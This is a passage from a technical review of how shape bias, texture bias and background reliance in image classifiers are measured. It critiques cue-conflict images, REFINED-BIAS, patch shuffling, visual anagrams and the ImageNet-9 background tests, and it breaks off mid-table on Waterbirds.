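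Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, a network that classifies an image by the small bottles in a bottle texture is using texture, even if it recognises each bottle by its outline. A low shape-bias score is consistent with this definition, but it does not show that the network ignores shape. The ambiguity mainly affects the manufactured objects, since the animal textures are usually patches of skin or fur. Colour affects both groups, because style transfer copies an elephant's grey along with its wrinkles.

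Kim and colleagues looked for signs of such mixing in the answers of many ImageNet-trained networks. They ranked the categories by how accurately networks recognised the shape in conflict images, then compared this ranking with those for silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer preserved an object's whole form, the ranking should resemble both. It resembled the ranking for edge drawings but not for silhouettes, which suggests that the shape cue consists largely of local contours. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated somewhat with accuracy on shape-only pictures. This is weak evidence that shape leaked into the textures, because the comparison covers just 16 categories and some may be easy for networks whatever the cue, though it fits Baker and colleagues' earlier finding that VGG-19 could still recognise silhouettes with rearranged parts.

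### The icons people clicked on

The human results may also be biased. People answered by clicking on icons that resembled silhouettes, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that these icons may have steered them towards the matching shape, especially when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues did not test this on conflict images. Their own experiment with people used written class names, but it measured how well people recognised pictures with one cue suppressed.

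The best available evidence that the response icons don't fully explain people's shape bias comes from a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people told to choose the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. They were also slower, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 under neutral instructions and 827 when told to choose the shape. Different people took part in each condition, but the delay is what one would expect if choosing the texture meant overriding a first impression. However, this group clicked on the same icons, so the experiment doesn't rule out their influence. Repeating the neutral condition with written names instead would separate the effect of the icons from a preference for shape. Icons alone seem unlikely to have produced 23 shape answers for every texture answer, but they may have inflated the figure.

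Poorly visible textures may also have inflated people's measured shape bias. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture class of conflict images. They named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People had recognised nearly all the texture pictures before style transfer, so the transfer probably made the textures harder to recognise, although naming two classes for one image is also a harder task. In either case, some shape answers in the original experiment may have come from people who could not identify the texture. If so, people's preference, like the networks', depends partly on how clearly each cue is visible.

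### REFINED-BIAS: separate pictures for each cue

Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, to deal with several of these problems together. They replaced the original categories, many of which have uninformative surfaces, such as the metal of cars and boats. The new set has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 photographs for each class, 6,000 in total.

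A shape picture is made by separating the object from its background, blurring its interior to suppress the texture, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. A texture picture is made by cutting patches of four sizes from inside the object, where none of its boundary is visible, and rearranging them. The pictures are then inspected by hand, and unclear ones are discarded.

The score uses the network's ranking of all its labels. If the correct label has rank *r* for a picture, the picture contributes 1/*r*, and the average over *N* pictures is the sensitivity:

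Shape-Sens = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*(shape)

Texture-Sens = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*(texture)

A network that ranks the correct label first, second and hundredth on three pictures scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would give it one third and treat the second and hundredth places alike. The benchmark also has a preference score:

shape preference = Shape-Sens / (Shape-Sens + Texture-Sens)

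This is also a ratio, so it can hide low sensitivity just as the old one does. The improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities themselves.

People find the new pictures much clearer than the conflict images. Sixty-six participants recognised 99% of the shape pictures and 87% of the texture pictures. Kim and colleagues also measured agreement between people using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. Kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the conflict images. The comparison somewhat favours the new set because its participants had only one cue to name in each picture.

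But each of these pictures contains only one of the two cues, so the network has no conflict to resolve. The benchmark therefore measures sensitivity to each cue, and its "preference" score compares the two sensitivities. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the question of whether they are still measuring preference. They answer that a preference is better grounded in what a model can use when each cue appears in pure form, because it then does not depend on a failure to recognise the competing cue. That is reasonable to measure, but it differs from preference under conflict. The shape and texture pictures also come from different classes, so the ratio compares recognising an hourglass by its contours with recognising a strawberry by its surface.

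The networks' results show how far the two kinds of score can differ. The last column below is derived from the two sensitivities that Kim and colleagues report. The bottom row gives results for the strongest version of one of the two types of adversarial training they tested. Adversarial training means training on pictures with small changes calculated to fool the network.

| Network | Shape bias, conflict images | Shape-Sens | Texture-Sens | Shape preference, REFINED-BIAS |
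|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% |
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

AlexNet has a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 on the conflict images but is much worse at recognising shapes shown alone. ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to the two cues, yet usually follows texture when they conflict. These results are compatible, since Model P has the same two traits. Kim and colleagues consider ResNet-50's even score a more reliable measure of its behaviour than its texture bias on conflict images, but the even score could equally be an accurate measure of a different property.

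The most surprising row is for adversarial training, which lowered the network's sensitivity to both cues, shape more than texture. Yet the network followed shape in about three quarters of the counted conflicts. Either the two sensitivities do not predict which cue a network follows, or adversarial training makes networks unusually insensitive to the particular textures that style transfer produces, but these data do not show which.

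### Checking a benchmark against expected results

Kim and colleagues validated REFINED-BIAS on 32 ResNet-50 networks. One was a baseline with simple training, and each of the others added another training method. They first wrote down how each method should affect the preference for shape, then used t-tests to check whether each group of networks differed from the baseline.

| Training method | Networks | Expected effect | Conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
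|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with conflicting cues, labelled by shape | 3 | more shape | *p* = 0.181 | *p* = 0.018 |
| Matching altered versions of the same picture | 3 | more shape | *p* = 0.684 | *p* = 0.009 |
| Distorted textures | 5 | more shape | *p* = 0.003 | *p* = 0.010 |
| Mixed or partly masked pictures | 8 | more shape | *p* = 0.0003 | *p* = 0.002 |
| Adversarial training | 12 | no effect | *p* = 0.00005 | *p* = 0.489 |

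Results from REFINED-BIAS matched all five expectations, with differences counted as significant below *p* = 0.05. Results from the conflict images matched only the expectation for distorted textures. On the conflict images, the networks trained on mixed pictures differed significantly from the baseline, but in the opposite of the expected direction, with all eight scoring slightly below it.

Kim and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the outcomes are "consistent with our intuition". This raises a problem of circularity, since a benchmark trusted for showing that shape-focused training works cannot also be independent evidence that it does. The benchmark could still provide new information about other networks, but only if the expectations were right. Kim and colleagues judged that the masked images of Tartaglini and colleagues and the suppression tests of Burgert and colleagues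 both fell short of the same criterion. Those results could instead mean that some of the training methods do not do what their designers intended.

At least one expectation is doubtful, because one of the three networks trained on conflicting cues had a final round of training on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which could have restored its use of texture. Its shape bias on the conflict images was 22.9%, close to the baseline's 22.2%, while the other two scored 36.6% and 31.3%. The conflict images may have measured all three correctly. With only three networks and such different scores, a t-test could easily miss an average increase.

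The choice of classes also matters. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with classes with less distinctive shapes or textures, none of the four expected increases was significant, and adversarial training now had a significant effect. They conclude that a reliable measurement needs distinctive classes. They may be right, but the validated result then holds for 20 classes chosen for their clear cues and may not apply to the rest of ImageNet.

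Some of the evidence for REFINED-BIAS does not depend on expectations about training. People can recognise its pictures, and the results changed little when Kim and colleagues skipped the manual inspection. Doshi and colleagues also found, using anagrams, that adversarial training raises shape bias without improving recognition of how an object's parts are arranged. The two tests gave different results for stylised training, which raised Shape-Sens from 0.56 to 0.73 in one network but had little or no effect on the anagram score. This is probably because the contour drawings preserve both local and global shape, whereas the anagrams test only the arrangement of parts.

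Networks with known limitations provide a better check, because we can work out from their design what a valid test should show. BagNets cannot combine information across the whole picture, so their shape scores should be low and should rise as their windows widen. Their Shape-Sens on REFINED-BIAS was 0.05 with windows of 9 pixels, 0.10 with 17 and 0.24 with 33, compared with 0.56 for ResNet-50. On the conflict images, the same three BagNets had shape biases of 6.5%, 4.8% and 6.2%. Both tests place them well below ResNet-50, but only the REFINED-BIAS scores rise with window size.

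## Removing or rearranging one cue at a time

Conflict images measure which cue a network prefers. To measure how much it relies on each cue, researchers suppress one at a time in ordinary photographs and record how much accuracy the network loses. Burgert and colleagues did this for shape, texture and colour, and found that ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when they broke up the shapes in a picture than when they smoothed away its texture. This looks like the opposite of the result from conflict images.

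### Shuffled pieces, smoothed surfaces and grey pictures

Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape by cutting a picture into a square grid and putting the pieces back in random order, which they call patch shuffling. With a 3 × 3 grid, each piece of their 224-pixel-wide pictures is about 75 pixels across and can hold a whole head or wheel, so they treat this as suppressing global shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, the pieces are about 37 pixels across and many heads and wheels are broken up too, so they treat this as suppressing local shape.

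The experiment used a bilateral filter to suppress texture and greyscale conversion to suppress colour. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, giving more weight to those with a similar colour. Fur and grain blur together, but the edge between a dark dog and a light wall mostly survives because pixels on opposite sides of it have little influence on each other.

The 800 photographs came from ImageNet, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Most were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, but airplanes, knives and ovens had too few of these, so researchers added others by hand. Such pictures probably contain several clear cues, any of which might be enough to identify the object, so the losses could be smaller than on typical photographs.

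Each of the 20 participants saw a given picture in only one of five versions (the original or one of four alterations). The picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise. Participants then clicked on one of 16 category names or a "not clear" button.

The score is the share of the original accuracy that remains:

accuracy kept = accuracy with the cue suppressed / accuracy on the original pictures

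| Observer | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

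Standard training makes 100 passes through ImageNet and alters the pictures only by random cropping and mirroring. The modern version makes 600 passes and alters them much more heavily.

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They add that modern training can greatly reduce this reliance on local shape, although it did not do so for EfficientNet. People were also most affected by the 6 × 6 shuffle, but lost much less accuracy than the standard ResNet-50.

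The ranking of the losses does not depend on the scoring rule. When Burgert and colleagues dropped their threshold of 0.5 and took the category with the highest probability, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36% with local shape suppressed and 84% with texture suppressed. They also suppressed two cues at once, using ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet and then on other photograph collections. These networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

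The size of the texture loss is less stable. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average accuracy kept was 24% under local-shape suppression and 62% under texture suppression. The ranking was the same in 88% of the classes, but the texture loss nearly doubled, from 20% to 38%. One likely reason is that many ImageNet classes are dog breeds. A network that loses the details of a dog's coat may confuse two breeds, which doesn't lower accuracy when both count as "dog".

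### How much of each cue remained

A larger loss after shuffling could mean that the network relies more on shape, or that shuffling does more damage to the picture. Burgert and colleagues measured what each alteration did to the pictures. Their texture score averages how much the brightness varies within small windows and how much of the picture's energy lies in fine detail. Their shape score compares the edges in the altered picture with those at the same positions in the original. An unaltered picture scores 1 on both.

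Bilateral filtering left a texture score of 0.52 and a shape score of 0.80, while a 6 × 6 shuffle left a texture score of 1.00 and a shape score of 0.18. By these measures, shuffling removed about 82% of the shape, but filtering removed only 48% of the texture.

The constructed Model P shows how much such a difference can matter. Its class score was 0.9 × shape strength + 1.0 × texture strength. Suppose recognition now requires a score of at least 1.2, and the measured scores serve as cue strengths.

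| Shape strength | Texture strength | Class score | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 | yes |
| 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.42 | yes |
| 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.16 | no |
| 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.47 | yes |
| 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.08 | no |

The model is the same in every row and always gives texture more weight. An experimenter who tested only the first three rows would still conclude that it relies on shape and hardly needs texture, and would conclude the reverse from the last two rows, where the strengths are exchanged.

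The real scores do not measure cue strength, however, and a texture score of 0.52 is not comparable to a shape score of 0.52. The shape score falls whenever an edge moves, even if the contour is intact. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) move a whole picture five pixels sideways, and the shape score drops substantially although the object is just as recognisable. A score of 0.18 after shuffling therefore does not mean that 18% of the useful shape information is left. The losses are plainly unmatched on the scores that Burgert and colleagues chose, but we cannot tell from those scores how large the mismatch really is.

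### The edges that shuffling adds

Shuffling also adds straight edges that are not part of any object, where pieces that were not neighbours before now meet. The texture score cannot reflect these added edges, because Burgert and colleagues capped it at 1, the value for the original picture.

They tested the effect of the edges separately. After shuffling a picture, they copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the joins and laid them over the original. The resulting image has the grid lines of a shuffled picture, but every piece is still in its place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the strips cover about 12% of the pixels.

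| Network | Grid | Lines only | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 × 4 | 87% | 84% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 8 × 8 | 91% | 35% |

Full shuffling always did more damage than the lines alone, so Burgert and colleagues are right that the lines do not explain the whole effect. But for the standard ResNet-50, the lines alone produced a third to a half of the loss. Part of this may be a real loss of shape, since the lines also interrupt the object's contours. The control did not include the 6 × 6 grid from the main experiment, but results for that grid presumably lie between those for the other two. If so, the 28% overstates how much the standard ResNet-50 depends on local shape, while the lines matter much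 less for ConvNeXtV2.

The edges could also have distorted the comparison between training methods. The modern training included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, and random erasing, which covers a rectangle of the picture. Both create straight edges like those in a shuffled picture, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced their results. In the line control with an 8 × 8 grid, the two ResNet-50s did almost equally badly with the lines alone, yet the modern one did far better after full shuffling, so familiarity with straight edges is unlikely to explain most of its advantage. The modern network may still have benefited from practice at recognising objects from fragments, which would help with shuffled pictures whether or not the network had changed how it uses shape.

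### Comparing the alterations at equal damage

Jiang and colleagues tried to put the shape and texture losses on a common scale. They built an 800-picture test set by the same procedure but altered the pictures differently. For texture, they used Gaussian blur, which averages neighbouring pixels without regard to their colour. For shape, they used grid distortion, which stretches and squeezes the picture. This bends contours without cutting them, so it adds no straight edges.

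Their scale measures how well the categories can still be told apart in the altered pictures. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several scales and positions, without using any of the networks under test. They then found the combinations of measurements that best separated the 16 categories in the unaltered pictures, and calculated

*J* = spread between the category averages / spread of the pictures around their own category's average

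A high *J* means that the categories form tight, well-separated groups. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of this separation that an alteration removes:

SDI = 1 − *J*(altered) / *J*(original)

If *J* falls from 2.0 to 0.5, for example, the SDI is 0.75. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of both alterations and compared the networks' accuracy at similar SDI values. All five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, contrary to Burgert and colleagues.

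The matching probably did not produce this reversal. Before matching, Jiang and colleagues tried one typical setting of each alteration, and four of the five CNNs already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Replacing shuffling with distortion, and the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, may therefore have mattered more than the common scale.

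Gaussian blur is also a poor way to isolate texture, because it softens contours. Using the same setting as Jiang and colleagues, Burgert and colleagues measured a shape score of 0.66 after Gaussian blur and 0.80 after bilateral filtering. Some of the accuracy lost under blur may therefore come from damage to shape.

Jiang and colleagues also used the same 800 pictures to find the best combinations of measurements and to calculate the original *J*. With up to 512 measurements per picture, the method can fit chance features of those pictures and exaggerate how well separated the categories were. Blur and distortion might then disturb the exaggerated part to different degrees. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, which helps, but Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements they used. Their experiment is good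 evidence that the ranking of shape and texture is not robust, but weaker evidence for the opposite ranking.

### Where local shape ends and texture begins

Even with a better common scale, studies would define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count the small bottles in a bottle texture as part of the texture. Burgert and colleagues define texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. They count the contours of parts as local shape, which would include the outline of each bottle.

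The alterations don't follow either definition exactly. The bilateral filter worked within a window 12 pixels across, so it can remove fine fur but could leave a zebra's stripes intact if they are much wider than the window. Patch shuffling does little to a surface that looks the same everywhere, such as a stone wall. Burgert and colleagues found unusually low reliance on local shape for stone walls, zebras, corn and spider's webs, among other classes.

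Their main result is that a standard ResNet-50 recognises most objects from scattered pieces 75 pixels wide, but few from pieces 37 pixels wide, and copes fairly well without fine surface detail. Setting aside the effect of the added edges, this suggests that the network uses patterns too large to fit reliably into the smaller pieces, such as an eye together with an ear. These patterns are larger than the grain of a surface and smaller than most whole objects. "Local shape" is a reasonable name for them, though the experiment doesn't show that the network responds to their contours rather than to the light and dark areas inside.

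Burgert and colleagues suggest that the CNNs in the cue-conflict experiment may have been relying on local shape when they seemed to rely on texture. This could explain the CNNs' answers when the texture is made of chairs or bottles, but not when a cat is covered in elephant skin, because a patch of skin doesn't show the shape of any part of an elephant.

The shuffling results neither contradict nor confirm the wider claim by Geirhos and colleagues that textures matter more to CNNs than *global* shapes. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the global arrangement was removed and 80% when the fine texture was removed, but the difference is small and the two alterations are unmatched. People kept 97% of their accuracy under the same 3 × 3 shuffle. This doesn't show that they ignore an object's overall form, because they may have been able to identify most of the objects from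 a single large piece.

### Squares with gratings and circles with dots

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ali Kayyam defends the original texture claim against Burgert and colleagues. Kayyam objects that suppression never removes a cue completely, so a network may still be using what remains. Burgert and colleagues concede that complete removal is impossible, and the texture score of 0.52 gives the objection some support. Kayyam adds in the abstract that researchers have mistaken sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape.

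Kayyam ran both kinds of test on pictures simple enough to control fully. Each picture was 28 × 28 pixels and contained either a square filled with a grating or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. In the 5,000 training pictures, the shape and the texture always went together, so a network could solve the task with either. The test used 2,000 pictures and four conditions:

- *Both cues.* Squares have gratings and circles have dots, as in training.
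- *Conflict.* Squares have dots and circles have gratings.
- *Texture only.* The texture fills the whole picture, so there is no outline.
- *Shape only.* The square or circle has neither texture.

Kayyam trained a CNN, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer from scratch, ten times for each condition, without altering the training pictures. The networks were almost perfect when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, accuracy by shape collapsed because the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The conflict and removal tests therefore both favour texture on these pictures, and Kayyam concludes that texture bias is real and that the two methods do not contradict each other.

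The experiment does show that a small network can ignore a shape that predicts the label perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues had found something similar with colour. But the two cues are again unequal in strength. A square 12 pixels wide covers 144 pixels and a circle of the same width about 113, so the shapes differ in only about 31 pixels near the corners, whereas a grating and a dot pattern differ across the whole interior. The texture is stronger still in the texture-only condition, because it fills the picture.

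The amount of texture matters for ImageNet networks too. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with object size in conflict images on white backgrounds. Kayyam's result could therefore change with a different pair of shapes or with textures that cover fewer pixels.

A more basic limit is that none of these networks was trained on photographs. Images of two shapes and two textures can't teach a network about ears or wheels, and a circle and a square at this size have few local parts to learn. The experiment therefore cannot show which cues a ResNet-50 learns from a million photographs in 1,000 classes, or how it weights them. Kayyam repeated the experiment with textured versions of two standard datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, which are more varied but still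 very different from ImageNet. Kayyam also attributes the bias to the architecture of CNNs, which is hard to reconcile with Hermann and colleagues' finding that CNNs can learn shape at least as easily as texture.

### The same sixteen pieces, arranged as two animals

Patch shuffling jumbles an object, so a network can fail because the picture looks strange. Doshi and colleagues avoid this with visual anagrams, which rearrange the pieces of one animal, such as a wolf, into another, such as an elephant.

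Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. At every step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the picture as it stood, described as a wolf, and once for the same picture with its 16 pieces rearranged, described as an elephant. The researchers moved the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places, combined it with the first, and removed the combined estimate from the picture. Over many steps, the picture came to resemble a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. They kept the surface similar in every picture by describing each one as a painting in plain black paint on a grey background.

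The main set has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal, including bears, frogs and turtles. For *N* pairs, with pictures *x*ᵢ and *x*′ᵢ that show the animals *y*ᵢ and *y*′ᵢ, the configural shape score is

CSS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 1(*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ and *f*(*x*′ᵢ) = *y*′ᵢ)

where *f* is the network's answer and 1(…) equals 1 if both answers are correct and 0 otherwise. A network that guesses among nine animals gets both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. One that uses only the pieces, regardless of their positions, must give the same answer to both pictures and scores 0.

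The supervised ViT-B/16 passed on 17 pairs (23.6%) and SigLIP on 56 (77.8%), though the two transformers have nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 passed on 12 pairs.

Requiring a network to get both pictures in a pair right makes the gap look larger than it would for single pictures. If getting one picture right were independent of getting the other right, the network's score would be the square of its accuracy on single pictures. Scores of 23.6% and 77.8% would then correspond to single-picture accuracies of about 49% and 88%. These figures are only illustrative, but they fit Doshi and colleagues' remark that even networks with low scores can recognise individual anagram pictures.

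Adjacent pieces meet differently in the two arrangements, so a network might in principle recognise the animals from small patterns at the joins. BagNets, which process only small windows of an image, would be well suited to this strategy, but they passed on 2, 1 and 4 pairs with windows of 9, 17 and 33 pixels, respectively. Such patterns are therefore unlikely to be enough, at least within 33 pixels.

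The contrast with SigLIP does not isolate the effect of learning from text. The supervised transformer learned from photographs, while SigLIP's captioned pictures probably included many paintings, so the black-paint style may have been less unusual for SigLIP. The way a transformer encodes each patch's position also matters. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each place in the grid. Five other supervised versions, which encode the positions of patches relative to each other, scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, so much of the gap might close without any text.

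The ranking of networks does not seem to depend on the particular 72 pairs used. Doshi and colleagues retested all 86 networks on 1,440 new pairs, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. Across the same networks, the anagram score and shape bias correlated at only 0.64. However, the pairs show only animals. Baker and colleagues had found that VGG-19 recognised the shapes of manufactured objects much better than those of animals, so a network's score might be different for tools or vehicles.

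A network can rely little on global shape in ordinary photographs and still be highly sensitive to it. A network that copes well with shuffled pictures relies little on the arrangement of their parts, but it must use arrangement to score well on anagrams. CLIP, which like SigLIP learned from pictures with text, kept the most accuracy of any network in the shuffling experiment, and Doshi and colleagues found language-trained transformers near the top of the anagram ranking. Such a network could identify a wolf from a few scattered pieces when the pieces are distinctive, and use their arrangement when they are not.

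### Disagreements about facts and about the word "biased"

Geirhos and colleagues say in the title of their paper that ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture, and Burgert and colleagues say in theirs that they are not. Much of this conflict is verbal, because "biased" refers to preferring texture in the first title and relying on it in the second. Model P, with its higher threshold, prefers texture but can appear to rely on shape more, so both titles could be true of the same ResNet-50. Whether the small bottles in a bottle texture count as shape is also a question of definition, which further tests of a network can't settle.

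Burgert and colleagues also deny that texture bias is inherent in CNNs. Here they disagree mainly with Kayyam, who regards the bias as built into the architecture. They disagree less with Geirhos and colleagues, who had themselves raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 81% by changing its training images. The disagreement with Kayyam is factual, and settling it requires experiments that vary architecture and training separately.

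Another factual question is whether a standard CNN loses more accuracy when shape is removed or when texture is removed, if the damage is equal. Burgert and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues give opposite answers, but they used different alterations, so their results conflict less directly than they seem to. A useful next test would compare patch shuffling, grid distortion, bilateral filtering and Gaussian blur on the same scale, with the same networks and pictures. It would also need a definition of equal damage that both sides accept, so the question is partly about what "equal damage" means.

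Researchers disagree much less about global shape. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after a 3 × 3 shuffle and passed only a sixth of the anagram pairs. Neither result alone would show that it makes little use of an object's overall arrangement, since people also do well on shuffled pictures and the anagrams are unusual paintings. Together, the two results make this likely, and none of these researchers claims otherwise.

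## Placing objects on different backgrounds

Altering an object's shape, texture or colour risks damaging the other two, but researchers can replace the background while leaving the object's pixels almost untouched. The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs for *Noise or Signal* (2020).

### The versions of ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues used WordNet to group ImageNet's narrow classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They did this because the narrow classes had too few photographs with a bounding box, a rectangle marking where the object is. The test set has 450 photographs per broad class.

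Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that estimates an object's outline. They then checked the test set by hand and discarded cut-outs that had missed the object or kept much of the old background. To make a background for another object, they filled the hole left by the original object with copies of the largest strip of the photograph outside its bounding box. They did not use a neural network, which could have filled the hole more smoothly, because they worried that it might have learned to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. That would put the original object's class back into the background.

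The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that they trained on ImageNet's photographs of the nine classes. Guessing would score 11.1%.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | cut out | from the object's own class | 89.9% |
| Only-FG | cut out | black | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Rand | cut out | from a random class | 75.6% |
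| Mixed-Next | cut out | from the next class in a fixed order | 71.2% |
| No-FG | blacked out along its outline | unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-T | replaced by copies of a background strip | unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | whole box blacked out | unchanged | 34.0% |

### Why the gap compares two composites

The background gap, or BG-gap, is the difference between two of these scores:

BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

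The difference is 14.3 percentage points for this network (89.9 − 75.6) and 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes (82.3 − 76.3).

The second network scored 96.2% on the original photographs. Measured from that score, the loss would be 19.9 points, more than three times the BG-gap. But the network loses 13.9 of those points when the object is placed on a different background from its own class, so a misleading scene cannot explain them. Both types of composite have rough edges, a new background with a patched area and sometimes traces of the old background. Subtracting one composite score from the other largely cancels the effects of these artefacts.

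The starting point can change which network looks best. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) presents a way of training image encoders on pictures with text, and reports that its encoder loses the least accuracy on both composites relative to the original photographs. That does not guarantee the smallest BG-gap. Suppose one network loses 5 points on Mixed-Same and 15 on Mixed-Rand, while another loses 8 and 16. The first loses less on both, but its BG-gap is 10 points and the second's is 8.

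The BG-gap combines two effects, because a suitable background can help and an unsuitable one can hurt. The score on black backgrounds can be used to separate them, but only approximately, because a black background is itself unusual. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes scored 84.1% on black backgrounds, 5.8 points more on backgrounds from the right class, and 8.5 points less on random ones. This comparison still shows that the BG-gap doesn't fit either of the earlier definitions neatly. Across the whole Mixed-Rand set the background is uninformative, as in a test of reliance, but in most individual pictures it conflicts with the object, as in a test of preference.

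Two ImageNet-trained networks that were less accurate than ResNet-50, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, had gaps of 13.6 and 11.9 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks tend to depend less on backgrounds, although the two networks that beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet had slightly larger gaps than it did. The researchers could not explain why training on all of ImageNet more than halved ResNet-50's gap. Using narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points in a separate experiment, and adding more pictures of the same classes barely changed it.

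Models with nearly equal gaps can also lose different shares of their accuracy. *OAMixer* (Kang, Mo and Shin, 2022) reports gaps of 23.75 and 23.39 points for two small vision transformers, DeiT-T and DeiT-S. DeiT-T's accuracy fell from 63.3% on same-class backgrounds to 39.6%, a relative drop of 38%, while DeiT-S's fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, a relative drop of 32%.

A network can have a much smaller gap if it discards the background early. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a model that first finds the object and then processes the picture again with the rest masked out. The model's BG-gap was 2.4 points. Masking the background later worked less well. On a version of the Waterbirds test described below, networks with late masks levelled off at about 76% accuracy, even with a perfect outline of the bird, while the two-stage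 model reached 86.2%. By the later layers, information from the background has probably spread into the parts of the representation that correspond to the object. Wang and Lu (2026) also found this in *Inference Dynamics* when they removed a cue's influence layer by layer.

### Backgrounds alone, and backgrounds chosen to mislead

Xiao and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 only on pictures in which background had replaced the object. It scored 50.3% on new pictures of the same kind and 49.1% on the original photographs. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about an object's class, but this experiment cannot show that an ordinary network uses it. The ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 17.8% on the background-only pictures.

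Some of the information in these pictures comes from how the object was covered rather than from the scene. A network trained only on objects against black still scored 22.6% on the background-only pictures. Xiao and colleagues infer that the size of the box covering the object reveals the object's size. Blacking out the object along its outline reveals even more, because its silhouette remains visible. This may explain much of the difference in accuracy between No-FG (55.8%) and Only-BG-B (34.0%), although the box also covers some background that the outline leaves in place.

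Xiao and colleagues searched for the background most likely to make a classifier mislabel each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

The 87.5% figure describes the worst case, and it depends on how many backgrounds the search includes. Suppose that each of 1,000 backgrounds independently had a 0.2% chance of making the network misclassify a given object. About 86% of objects would then be misclassified on at least one background, although the network would classify 99.8% of the combinations correctly. Real backgrounds are less uniform than this, as the insect example shows. But the 87.5% figure is compatible with the 75.6% accuracy on random backgrounds, and it does not mean that changing the background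 usually causes an error.

Xiao and colleagues estimate that a network trained on the smaller set of original ImageNet-9 photographs needs the background to classify about 35% of its test pictures correctly. They counted the pictures that the network classified correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background. This count doesn't control for the effect of cutting and pasting, which probably accounts for part of the 35%. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 73.8% even when the new background came from the right class.

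### Waterbirds: planting the correlation

In another design, researchers create the correlation between object and background themselves. The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, mostly matching the type of bird. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training pictures in each group:

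| Bird | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
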